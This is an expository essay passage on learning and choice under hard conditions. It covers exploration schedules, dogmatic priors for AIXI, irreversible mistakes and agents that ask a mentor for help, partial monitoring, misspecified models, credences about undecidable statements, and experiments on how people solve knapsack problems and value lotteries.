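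### Exploring less and less often

The usual remedy is exploration, which is built into both Exp4 and the auction among hypotheses. A simpler agent can explore at a slowly falling rate, so that its loss per round from exploring shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the agent tries the doubtful option with probability 1/√t in round t. It will make about 200 tries in 10,000 rounds. If the option really did yield 0.5, the agent would lose about 20 in total from those tries, compared with the 3,000 it could lose by never trying the option.

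The more firmly the agent holds its belief, the more tries it needs to correct the mistake. If it treats its estimate of 0.5 as the average of 100 earlier tries, it needs about 34 more to raise the estimate above 0.6. With this schedule, that takes about 300 rounds, and the agent loses about 85 in reward before it switches. If it explored with probability 1/t instead, 34 tries would take about 3 × 10^14 rounds.

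Under both schedules, the expected number of tries grows without limit, so the agent is sure to keep trying the option. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that it can still miss something that shows only at very rare moments. If the doubtful option gives good results only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability 1/t will, on average, try it in just one of those rounds. A rate that falls more slowly would help here, but it would miss even rarer opportunities.

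### A prior that never looks

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an ideal Bayesian agent with no exploration schedule may never explore, even though it counts the value of information when it compares its options. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI gives some credence to every environment that a program could simulate, and it maximises its expected future reward, with distant rewards counting for less.

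In a simple version of their argument, the agent has a credence of 2/3 that it will keep getting its usual rewards as long as it takes the sure 0.6, but will never get any reward again once it tries anything else. It spreads the other 1/3 over all the computable environments. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent values trying something else at 1/3 at most and keeps taking the 0.6. While it does, this threat predicts the same rewards as all the other hypotheses combined, so Bayes' rule leaves the credence at 2/3 and the agent never tries anything else.

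Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. They construct one for every policy that a program can carry out, and the agent follows that policy as long as its expected rewards do not fall too close to zero. The agent learns to predict rewards only for the actions it takes. The agent also gives some credence to the truth, so keeping an open mind is not enough, just as it was not enough for Nachbar's players.

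One objection is that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that their priors are unnatural, but they know of no successful definition of a natural prior. The result also has exceptions. For example, in a class of environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, a Bayesian agent approaches the best possible performance if it looks further and further ahead.

Another way out is to make the agent explore even when its prior makes exploring look bad. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and acts for a while as if it were true. Sooner or later, the agent in the example will pick a hypothesis that favours the other option, and the first reward it gets from that option will refute the threat.

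### Mistakes that cannot be undone

If the threat had been true, the agent's first experiment would have ruined it. Slowly reducing the rate of exploration does not remove this danger. Suppose each try of the doubtful option has a 1% chance of ending all future rewards. An agent that explores with probability 1/√t in round t then has about an 86% chance of ruin within 10,000 rounds. With probability 1/t, the chance is only about 9%. Given unlimited time, both agents are certain to be ruined because the number of tries has no limit, which is also what ensured they would learn.

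Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result about agents guaranteed to approach optimal performance in every computable environment. Such an agent can never rule out that some untried course of action leads to near-perfect rewards, so it has to keep trying everything. If the real environment offers no near-perfect rewards that last forever, then with probability 1 the agent eventually either is destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that cannot cause its own destruction has lost much of its power to act.

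An agent in a trap it can never leave still counts as optimal, because the definition of optimal performance compares it with the best policy available from its current position. Leike and Hutter raise the same problem about BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added exploration, and note that it has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more the agent expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) asks for help when its situation is unlike those it has asked about before.

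This second paper also sets a stricter target than low average regret. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 in each of 10,000 rounds has a 37% chance of avoiding it in all of them. The paper therefore requires the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe in every round to shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. An agent without a mentor has to rely on its prior to judge which untried options are dangerous, as the dogmatic agent did.

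### Signals that reveal too little

An agent can also try every option and learn nothing useful. *Partial monitoring* is the study of repeated choices in which the agent sees a signal instead of its payoff. The agent knows in advance what loss and what signal each act would produce under each outcome, but it does not see the outcome.

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses the example of a spam filter that marks each message as spam or lets it through. Each mistake adds a loss of 1, but the filter receives no feedback on whether it was right. It can also answer "don't know", which adds a loss of c and reveals whether the message was spam.

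Without the option of checking, the filter cannot learn. Suppose that either all of its 10,000 messages are spam or none are. It receives the same signals in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it marks 7,000 messages as spam, it makes 3,000 mistakes in the first case and 7,000 in the second. However it divides the messages, the mistakes in the two cases add up to 10,000, so it makes at least 5,000 in one of them. In each case, one of the two fixed answers, marking every message as spam or marking none, would make no mistakes.

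Now suppose the filter can check, but c is above 1/2. Checking is never the best act, because always giving the more common answer is wrong at most half the time. After n checks on randomly chosen messages, the filter can estimate the share of spam to within roughly 1/√n. An estimation error of that size could add about T/√n wrong answers over T messages. The number of checks equals the number of added wrong answers when n is T^(2/3), which is about 464 for 10,000 messages.

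Learning is much easier when the loss from a check, c, is smaller. If c is 0.2, the filter should mark everything as spam when fewer than 20% of messages are genuine, let everything through when fewer than 20% are spam, and check everything in between. The choice between marking and checking is unclear only when the share of genuine messages is close to 20%. Both options then have nearly the same average loss, so the filter can get the information it needs by checking, with almost no added loss.

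Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that every game with finitely many acts, outcomes and signals belongs to one of four classes. The class names come from earlier work, including *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011), which classified most games with two outcomes.

| Class | Lowest regret the agent can guarantee | Effect of 100 times as many rounds | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
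| Trivial | 0 | None | Checking is free |
| Easy | About √T | 10 times the regret | Checking costs up to 1/2 |
| Hard | About T^(2/3) | 22 times the regret | Checking costs more than 1/2 |
| Hopeless | Proportional to T | 100 times the regret | The filter cannot check |

Earlier researchers left out games in which some act can tie for best but is never the only best one, such as checking when c is exactly 1/2. Lattimore and Szepesvári include these games because such an act may be the only source of useful signals.

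Later work has found the same growth rates in other settings. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) uses similar conditions to separate easy, hard and hopeless cases when losses depend linearly on hidden quantities. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) considers agents that are penalized each time they switch acts. Unless each act reveals enough about the others, the agents' regret must grow at nearly the T^(2/3) rate or faster.

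No algorithm can help the filter in the hopeless game. Somebody has to add a new act, such as paying a person to read a few hundred messages. The regulator in the drug trial cannot get such a check, so it has to use a rule for single choices, such as minimax regret, even if it faces the decision many times.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Bayes' rule redistributes credence among the hypotheses an agent starts with. If they are all false, more data can still make the agent certain of one of them. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent considers only four possible probabilities of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. As it sees more tosses, its credence in 0.6 tends to 1.

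The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, credence concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. The divergence is the average of ln(q/p), where q is the true probability of what the agent observes and p is the probability that the hypothesis gives it. With the fair coin, the hypothesis of 0.6 has a divergence of about 0.02, and its nearest rival, 0.3, has a divergence of about 0.09. A run of 100 tosses with 50 heads multiplies the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 by about 800.

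The agent now puts a value of 0.6 on a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. It loses 0.1 on average each time it buys one at that price, and more tosses only strengthen its belief.

If two hypotheses fit equally well, the agent may never settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75, and each tail divides them by three. In an endless series of tosses, heads and tails will each at some point lead by any given number, so the agent keeps switching between being almost certain of one hypothesis and almost certain of the other.

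Someone who compared the agent's forecasts with the results would soon notice the problem. If the probability of heads were 0.6, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would be more than six standard deviations below the expected 600. But the agent gives no credence to anything outside its list of hypotheses, so updating by Bayes' rule never leads it to look further. It needs a separate check on its forecasts, such as the no-overestimation requirement for reward-learning agents, and then new hypotheses.

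### Acts that keep an error alive

In many decisions, unlike with the coin, the agent's beliefs affect its actions, which in turn affect the data it sees. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for such decisions. The agent's actions must be optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs must fit the data from those actions at least as well as any other hypothesis it considers. They prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

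In one of their examples, to which we add numbers here, an agent is overconfident about her ability. Suppose a salesperson's average output is (ability + effort) × r, where r is the return to effort, and an effort of e reduces her payoff by e²/2. Her ability is 1 and r is 4, so her best effort is 4, which gives her an average payoff of (1 + 4) × 4 − 8 = 12. But she is certain that her ability is 4, and she tries to learn only r.

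Suppose she starts with the correct value of r and an effort of 4. She expects an output of 32 and gets 20. Since she never doubts her ability, she concludes that r is 20/8 = 2.5 and reduces her effort to 2.5. Her output then falls to 14, which lowers her estimate of r to about 2.15, and so on. (This assumes that she uses only her latest results. Using all of them would slow the decline but not change where it ends.)

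She ends up with an effort of 2 and an estimate of 2. She expects an output of (4 + 2) × 2 = 12 and gets (1 + 2) × 4 = 12. The output no longer surprises her, and she earns 10 per period instead of 12.

Exploration alone would not correct her. If she alternated between efforts of 0 and 4, her average outputs would be 4 and 20, while her model would predict 4r and 8r. No value of r fits both, and the best fit is 2.2. If she were willing to question her estimate of her ability, she could work out both r and her ability from the same two results. Four more units of effort produce 16 more units of output, so r is 4 and her ability is 1.

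In another example from the 2014 paper, an instructor praises or criticises students after each performance. His comments have no effect, and each performance is independent of the last, so students who do badly usually do better next time and those who do well usually do worse. If the instructor overlooks this and praises every above-average performance, he will conclude that criticism improves the next performance by about 0.8 standard deviations and praise lowers it by as much, and teaching more students will make him more certain.

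An agent's actions can also keep undermining its beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. On average, it would sell 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher one, so charging 2 is better, with average revenue of 68 rather than 20. The monopolist assumes that sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5, but the true values are 42 and 4.

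If the seller always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3, which predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so it raises the price. If it always charges 10, the hypotheses that fit best predict revenue of 54 to 60 at a price of 2, so it cuts the price back to 2. It can therefore never settle on one price. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 in one period out of 36.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes an agent that uses Thompson sampling with two options and two false hypotheses. Suppose each hypothesis implies that a different option is best. If one hypothesis fits the results of both options better than the other does, the agent becomes certain of it. If each hypothesis fits better than the other on the option it implies is best, the agent becomes certain of one of them, and which one depends on chance. If each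 fits worse on the option it implies is best, the agent switches between them forever.

For example, suppose two options have noisy payoffs that average 0.6 and 0.9. One hypothesis puts the averages at 0.6 and 0.5, and the other at 0.3 and 0.9. Each is exactly right about the average payoff of the option it recommends. If the agent settles on the first hypothesis, it earns 0.3 less per round on average than it could, forever, even though it uses the same method that fixed the problem with the dogmatic prior.

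### Statements that never pay out

Some bets can never pay out, such as a bet that a program will run forever. Payoffs can still show that an agent's credences in such outcomes were too high, but not that they were too low. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 programs a probability of 0.7 of running forever. If 60 of them halt within a year, at most 40 can run forever, so the agent was too confident. But if it gives each a probability of 0.1 and none of them halts, the results never contradict it, because the programs could all halt later.

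An agent can sometimes use logic to settle a question that payoffs cannot. If a program halts, the usual axioms of arithmetic prove that it does, because a record of the run can serve as the proof. So if someone shows that these axioms neither prove nor refute "this program never halts", the program never halts. Goldbach's conjecture is true exactly when a program that searches for counterexamples never halts, so a proof that the conjecture is independent of these axioms would establish that it is true. But the agent would have to trust stronger axioms to accept that proof, as with the consistency of arithmetic.

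This argument doesn't apply to the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. If the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they cannot refute the hypothesis, as Gödel showed in 1938, or prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963. *Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (2022) informally introduces Cohen's method, forcing. Adding either the hypothesis or its negation to the axioms lets us prove nothing new about what any program does, so no computation can count for or against it.

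An agent's other credences still put some limits on its credence in the hypothesis. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) applies the usual laws of probability to sentences, so the agent's credences in the hypothesis and its negation must sum to 1. An agent that breaks this rule might sell two tickets for less than 1 in total, one paying 1 if the hypothesis is true and the other paying 1 if it is false. But if the hypothesis is never settled, neither ticket pays, and the agent loses money only if the buyer can exchange the pair for 1 without anyone knowing which ticket has won.

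Credences about other subjects, such as chance, can also bear on the continuum hypothesis. Suppose a pointer stops at a random point on a circle, and the chance of any single point is 0. We might assume that every set of points has a chance, possibly 0, of containing the stopping point, and that the chances of non-overlapping sets on an infinite list add up to the chance that the pointer stops in one of them. Stefan Banach and Kazimierz Kuratowski proved in 1929 that these assumptions contradict the continuum hypothesis. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) uses this theorem to argue against the hypothesis.

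An agent with a credence of 0.8 in the assumptions can therefore have a credence of at most 0.2 in the hypothesis. But someone who believes the hypothesis can just as consistently reject the assumptions, and mathematicians usually accept that some sets have no defined probability. Coherence rules out high credence in both the assumptions and the hypothesis, but it doesn't determine which to give up. Logical induction doesn't either, since it doesn't fix the probability of an independent sentence.

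A bet on whether mathematicians will adopt the continuum hypothesis as an axiom by 2100 could be settled, but it would test an agent's beliefs about mathematicians rather than about the hypothesis. If none of the agent's payoffs depend on the hypothesis itself, a wrong credence in it doesn't reduce those payoffs.

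## How people choose when they cannot work out the answer

Someone filling a suitcase or dividing a budget may know what every item is worth and how much space or money it takes. The best selection follows from these facts, but finding it can take more work than anyone will do. Researchers have reproduced such choices in experiments where the researchers know the best selection and pay participants for coming close to it.

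### Packing a knapsack

In the *knapsack problem*, every item has a value and a weight, and the aim is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. No known method stays fast on every such problem as the number of items grows.

One shortcut, the *greedy* method, adds items in order of value per unit of weight until nothing more fits. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) gives an example with ten items and a weight limit of 265. The greedy method picks five items worth 322 and leaves 42 units of room, one unit too few for the lightest remaining item. The best set has only three items, which together weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375.

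A person can also put a few items in the knapsack first and fill the rest greedily. The problem's *Sahni-k*, a measure of its difficulty, is the smallest number of items the person must put in first to reach the best set. It is 0 if the greedy method finds the best set by itself. In the example it is 3, because starting with any one or two items still leads to a worse set.

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems. Each person tried every problem twice, with up to four minutes per attempt. They earned between $0 and $4 per attempt, in proportion to the value of the items they chose, plus a $5 fee for taking part.

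People found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, but their sets were worth 97.4% of the best value on average. A knapsack filled at random would have been worth 85.3%. People typically tried 14 different sets per attempt, and the same amount of random search would have found the best set about 10% of the time. They tended to start with the greedy method and then swap items. Those who swapped several items at once did better on the problems with a high Sahni-k. They rarely removed a wrong item they had put in early.

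People succeeded in about three quarters of attempts when Sahni-k was 0, but in only about 7% when it was 4. An earlier study that gave the same problems to 124 people found the same relationship. Sahni-k, which computer scientists developed for an algorithm, therefore also predicts which problems people find hard.

Participants did most of their searching after the average set had stopped improving. Murawski and Bossaerts say this violates the economic principle that people stop when more effort is no longer worthwhile. But people who can't tell whether a better set exists can't know that the average gain has reached zero, and the participants had nothing else to do with the time. People may also direct their effort poorly. *Not so smart?*, a drug study that used the same eight problems, found that "smart" drugs increased people's effort but lowered its quality.

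Of the people who found the best set on their first attempt, 31% missed it on the second. Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that most of them hadn't known they were right, much like the agent in the halting bet. Some may simply have forgotten which items they had chosen.

The sample was small, and eight problems were too few to separate the effect of Sahni-k from the effect of awkward arithmetic. The payments also gave people little reason to look for the best set. If earnings were proportional to value, choosing a set worth 2.6% less than the best one reduced their pay by about ten cents per attempt.

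### Why trying sets at random teaches so little

Bossaerts and colleagues argue that people can't handle this kind of difficulty the way they handle ordinary risk. They compare the knapsack with an investment that will pay either 1 or 0. The investor receives signals that are each right 70% of the time. After 30 signals, typically 21 point to the right answer and 9 to the wrong one, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 26,000.

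In the knapsack example, 82 sets have no room for another item. An agent that keeps drawing one of these sets at random has a 31% chance of drawing the best one within 30 draws. It needs about 245 draws to raise that chance to 95%, so listing all 82 sets would be much quicker. (Bossaerts and colleagues give 5% instead of 31% and about 400 draws instead of 245, but their figures do not follow from a 1 in 82 chance per draw.)

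They conclude that probabilities and Bayes' rule are a poor way to represent uncertainty about a hard calculation, and that deduction often works better. Their example supports a narrower conclusion, because their agent forgets which sets it has tried and updates its beliefs by a formula they made up. An agent that remembered would need at most 82 draws. Random trials work very well in the Miller–Rabin test for primes, but their value depends on how much each trial reveals, and trying one knapsack reveals little about the others.

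Their other argument is stronger. Savage's theory assumes that people can rank all their options, but if finding the best option is intractable, nobody can reliably choose it. This is true even if people only behave *as if* they had found it, because their choices would still be solutions to the intractable problem. Liu has since proved a related limit on Bayesian choice, but neither result shows what people do instead.

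### Unknown odds and laborious odds

Most people would rather bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture. Daniel Ellsberg described this preference in 1961, and economists call it *ambiguity aversion*. If people also avoid bets whose odds they could calculate with some effort, some apparent ambiguity aversion may be a dislike of hard problems.

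In *Ellsberg Revisited* (2007), Yoram Halevy asked 104 people to price bets that paid $2, and another 38 to price bets that paid $20. Each bet was on the colour of a ball drawn from one of four urns, each holding ten balls. The first urn held five red and five black balls, and the second held an unknown mixture. A random draw set the number of red balls in the third urn anywhere from 0 to 10, and in the fourth at either 0 or 10.

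A bet on red wins half the time in the third and fourth urns, just as in the first, but people have to combine two stages of chance to see this. Those who priced the bets on these three urns equally usually gave the bet on the unknown urn the same price, and few other people did. *The Rich Domain of Risk* (Armantier and Treich, 2016) also reports a close link between people's attitudes to unknown odds and their attitudes to known but complicated ones.

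Attitudes to compound risk and to ambiguity are not identical. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) repeated the comparison in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* and found a much weaker link than Halevy had. Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016) concluded in *Ellsberg Paradox* that aversion to complexity plays a separate role from aversion to ambiguity.

Even with the unknown urn, people may miss a useful calculation. If they can choose which colour to bet on, they can decide by tossing a fair coin, which gives them an even chance of winning whatever the mixture, as the economist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961. Tossing a coin does not help the health service with its missing patients, because the service can't arrange to win when treatment B is bad.

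### Doubt and the pull towards the middle

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber measured how unsure people are of their own answers in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023). They asked people what a lottery was worth to them, then how certain they were that its true value to them lay within a narrow range around that answer. They asked similar questions about estimates of probabilities and economic forecasts.

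People with more doubt responded less to the stated probabilities, and their answers stayed closer to a middle value, such as half the prize. When Enke and Graeber made the problems more complex, people reported more doubt and their answers moved further towards the middle.

In a simple version of their explanation, people average their own calculation with a default answer, and give the default more weight when they are less sure. Suppose a lottery pays $25 with probability 0.9, so its average payoff is $22.50. A person who gives 70% of the weight to this figure and 30% to a default of $12.50 will answer $19.50. If the probability is 0.1, the average payoff is $2.50 and the same person will answer $5.50.

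This person seems to dislike risk when a gain is likely and to enjoy it when a gain is unlikely. With losses of $25 instead of gains, the same averaging gives −$19.50 and −$5.50, so the person seems to enjoy risk when the loss is likely and to dislike it when the loss is unlikely. Psychologists call this the *fourfold pattern*. The best-known account is *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. In their theory, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller.

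A person may doubt a lottery's value because they are unsure of the calculation, or because they have done it correctly but are still unsure how much they dislike risk. Enke and Graeber's question does not separate the two.

### The same pattern without risk

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compares lotteries with riskless payments that require the same calculation. Oprea showed people 100 boxes, for example 90 that each contained $25 and 10 that were empty. In the lottery version, a person received the contents of one box opened at random. In the riskless version, which he calls a *mirror*, the person received the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 in this example.

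In his main experiment, 184 online participants valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors by choosing between the boxes and a rising list of simple amounts. Each participant received $6 and had a 20% chance of also receiving the outcome of one randomly selected choice.

Risk preferences can't explain why anyone would value the mirror at less than $22.50. But people undervalued mirrors with many full boxes and overvalued mirrors with few, and did the reverse for losses. Overall, the fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

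Oprea also tested *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose half the boxes contain $14 and half contain −$10. The mirror pays $2 for certain, so a person who refuses it because of the negative boxes gives up $2 without avoiding any risk. By this kind of measure, loss aversion was about 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

People who showed the patterns in lotteries also tended to show them in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. The patterns were stronger among people who decided quickly, gave inconsistent answers or doubted their own choices, which fits Enke and Graeber's account.

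Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem. Hard arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main cause, because using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. In a separate group of 113 students with payments five times as high, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both versions. In this group, the pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

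Risk may still make a problem harder. Oprea describes experiments by Martinez-Marquina and colleagues (2019), in which people bid too much for an object of uncertain value. The rate of overbidding was 20 percentage points lower when the object was certain to be worth its average value.

### Confusion, noise or effort

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, argue that Oprea's instructions confused people. Three quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. The other quarter mostly valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

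The four critics add, in a later abstract that Wu (2025) posted for them in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, that noisy answers alone can produce the patterns. For example, if 70% of people correctly value a mirror at $22.50 and the other 30% pick a random number between $0 and $25, the average answer is $19.50. This is the same average as in the example with the default, although nobody has shifted their answer towards the middle. People who are careless in one version would also tend to be careless in the other, which would create a correlation between answers in the two versions.

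In this example, the median answer is exactly right, so it matters which statistic researchers use. Oprea (2025) shows in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that among people who made no mistakes on the questions, the median mirror valuations were at or near the correct values, but the means still showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion. Mirror and lottery valuations were about as strongly correlated in this group as in the whole sample. About three quarters of the errors went in the direction that prospect theory predicts.

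However, pure guessing could explain that last figure. If people guess evenly between $0 and $25, 90% of guesses are below $22.50 and 75% are below $18.75, so guessing alone could produce a three-to-one imbalance.

Oprea has a better answer to the charge of confusion. The questions were meant to teach the payment rule, and people couldn't continue until they had answered correctly. The rate of mistakes on the relevant questions fell by more than half as people went on. Only 10% of people answered every relevant mirror question in a way that suggested they had mistaken a mirror for a lottery. Oprea thinks most mistakes came from low effort, which would also explain why people who made more mistakes showed the patterns more strongly in lotteries.

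The two sides therefore agree that many answers contain a lot of error, and they disagree mainly about its cause. Either way, researchers can't infer a person's taste for risk directly from the average price of a lottery. But the most careful participants treated lotteries and mirrors differently, which suggests that some people have such a taste. In *Reply to Data Colada*, a response to a blog post about the dispute, Oprea denies that his paper rejects prospect theory. He regards the theory as a description of behaviour and questions what that behaviour reveals.

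### Learning which strategy to use

People in these experiments mostly got no feedback that would help them choose a better method. In *SSL: A Theory of How People Learn to Select Strategies* (2006), Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto studied what happens when people do get such feedback. In one task, people used several facts about each of two companies to judge which was more creditworthy, and then learned whether they were right.

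A person could use a strategy called *take-the-best*, in which they check the most reliable fact first and decide on the first fact that favours one company. They could instead weigh all the facts. Rieskamp and Otto arranged the companies so that one strategy would work better than the other.

In their model, a person has a score qₜ(i) for each strategy i in round t, and uses that strategy with probability

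pₜ(i) = qₜ(i) / Σⱼ qₜ(j).

After each round, the person adds the payoff rₜ to the score of the strategy they used and leaves the other scores unchanged:

qₜ₊₁(i) = qₜ(i) + rₜ.

The model also keeps every score slightly above zero. If take-the-best and another strategy both have a score of 5, a person uses each half the time. A payoff of 1 from take-the-best raises the probability of using it to 6/11 (about 0.55), while a loss of 1 lowers it to 4/9 (about 0.44). If both scores are 50, a payoff of 1 raises the probability only to about 0.505, so habits become harder to change as scores grow with practice. Exponential weighting, by contrast, also uses the results of methods the agent did not follow.

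In four experiments, people's judgements improved with feedback, and after enough practice the strategy that performed best also best predicted their answers. The model predicted these answers more accurately than three extended versions of itself and a model in which people compare each case with similar ones they remember. The evidence for the model is indirect, because researchers see only the answers and different strategies often give the same answer.

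Its main weakness is that each strategy has a single score for all problems. Suppose half the problems are of one type and half of another. Take-the-best is right 90% of the time on the first type and 50% on the second, and the reverse is true of weighing all the facts. Each strategy is right 70% of the time overall, so the scores give no reason to prefer either. A person who learned to match the strategy to the type of problem would be right 90% of the time.

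Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that people do learn this. In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), a person uses features of a problem to predict how well each strategy will do and how long it will take. The estimated value of a strategy is

predicted payoff − (value of a unit of time × predicted time).

In Lieder and Griffiths's model, people learn to predict how well each strategy will work on a given problem and weigh that against the time it will take. They also try different strategies, because their predictions are still uncertain. For instance, someone sorting a list might learn that one method is quicker for short, nearly sorted lists and another for long, jumbled ones. In four new experiments, the model explained people's choices better than models without such predictions.

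Bossaerts and colleagues object to theories in which people allocate mental effort optimally, because calculating the best allocation would be as intractable as the original problem. Learned predictions partly avoid this objection, since a person can use them without making that calculation. But the person still has to notice the right features. In the knapsack experiment, nobody could calculate a problem's Sahni-k without already knowing the solution.

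### When a mistake is too small to matter

These experiments show that people often miss the best answer but still search in an orderly way, and change strategies when feedback gives them a reason to. Whether this is irrational depends on how much they would have gained from a better answer and how much effort it would have taken to find.

In Oprea's main experiment, a person who valued the $22.50 mirror at $19.50 would choose $20, $21 or $22 over it, losing $2.50, $1.50 or $0.50 if that choice was paid out. But each person made 28 valuations and had only a 20% chance of being paid, based on a single choice. If each valuation involved about 25 choices, the expected loss from this mistake was about 0.13 cents. By Good's standard, which subtracts the effort of thinking from its benefit, a rough guess may have been better. Oprea allows that such mistakes could be optimal once this effort is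 counted.

That doesn't show that people put in the right amount of effort, because nobody measured how taxing a second of thought was for them. A person may also be just as careless about a pension, where the same proportional error would be very expensive.

People can calculate a lottery's average payoff correctly and still disagree about what the lottery is worth. Someone who learned that a mirror paid $22.50 would have no reason to prefer a sure $19.50, but might reasonably prefer the $19.50 to a lottery with the same average. Oprea notes that telling people a lottery's average payoff seems to change their valuations very little. One explanation is that they dislike the risk. Oprea's explanation is that they still have to work out how much they dislike it, which is a hard problem, and the experimenter has no way to look up the answer.
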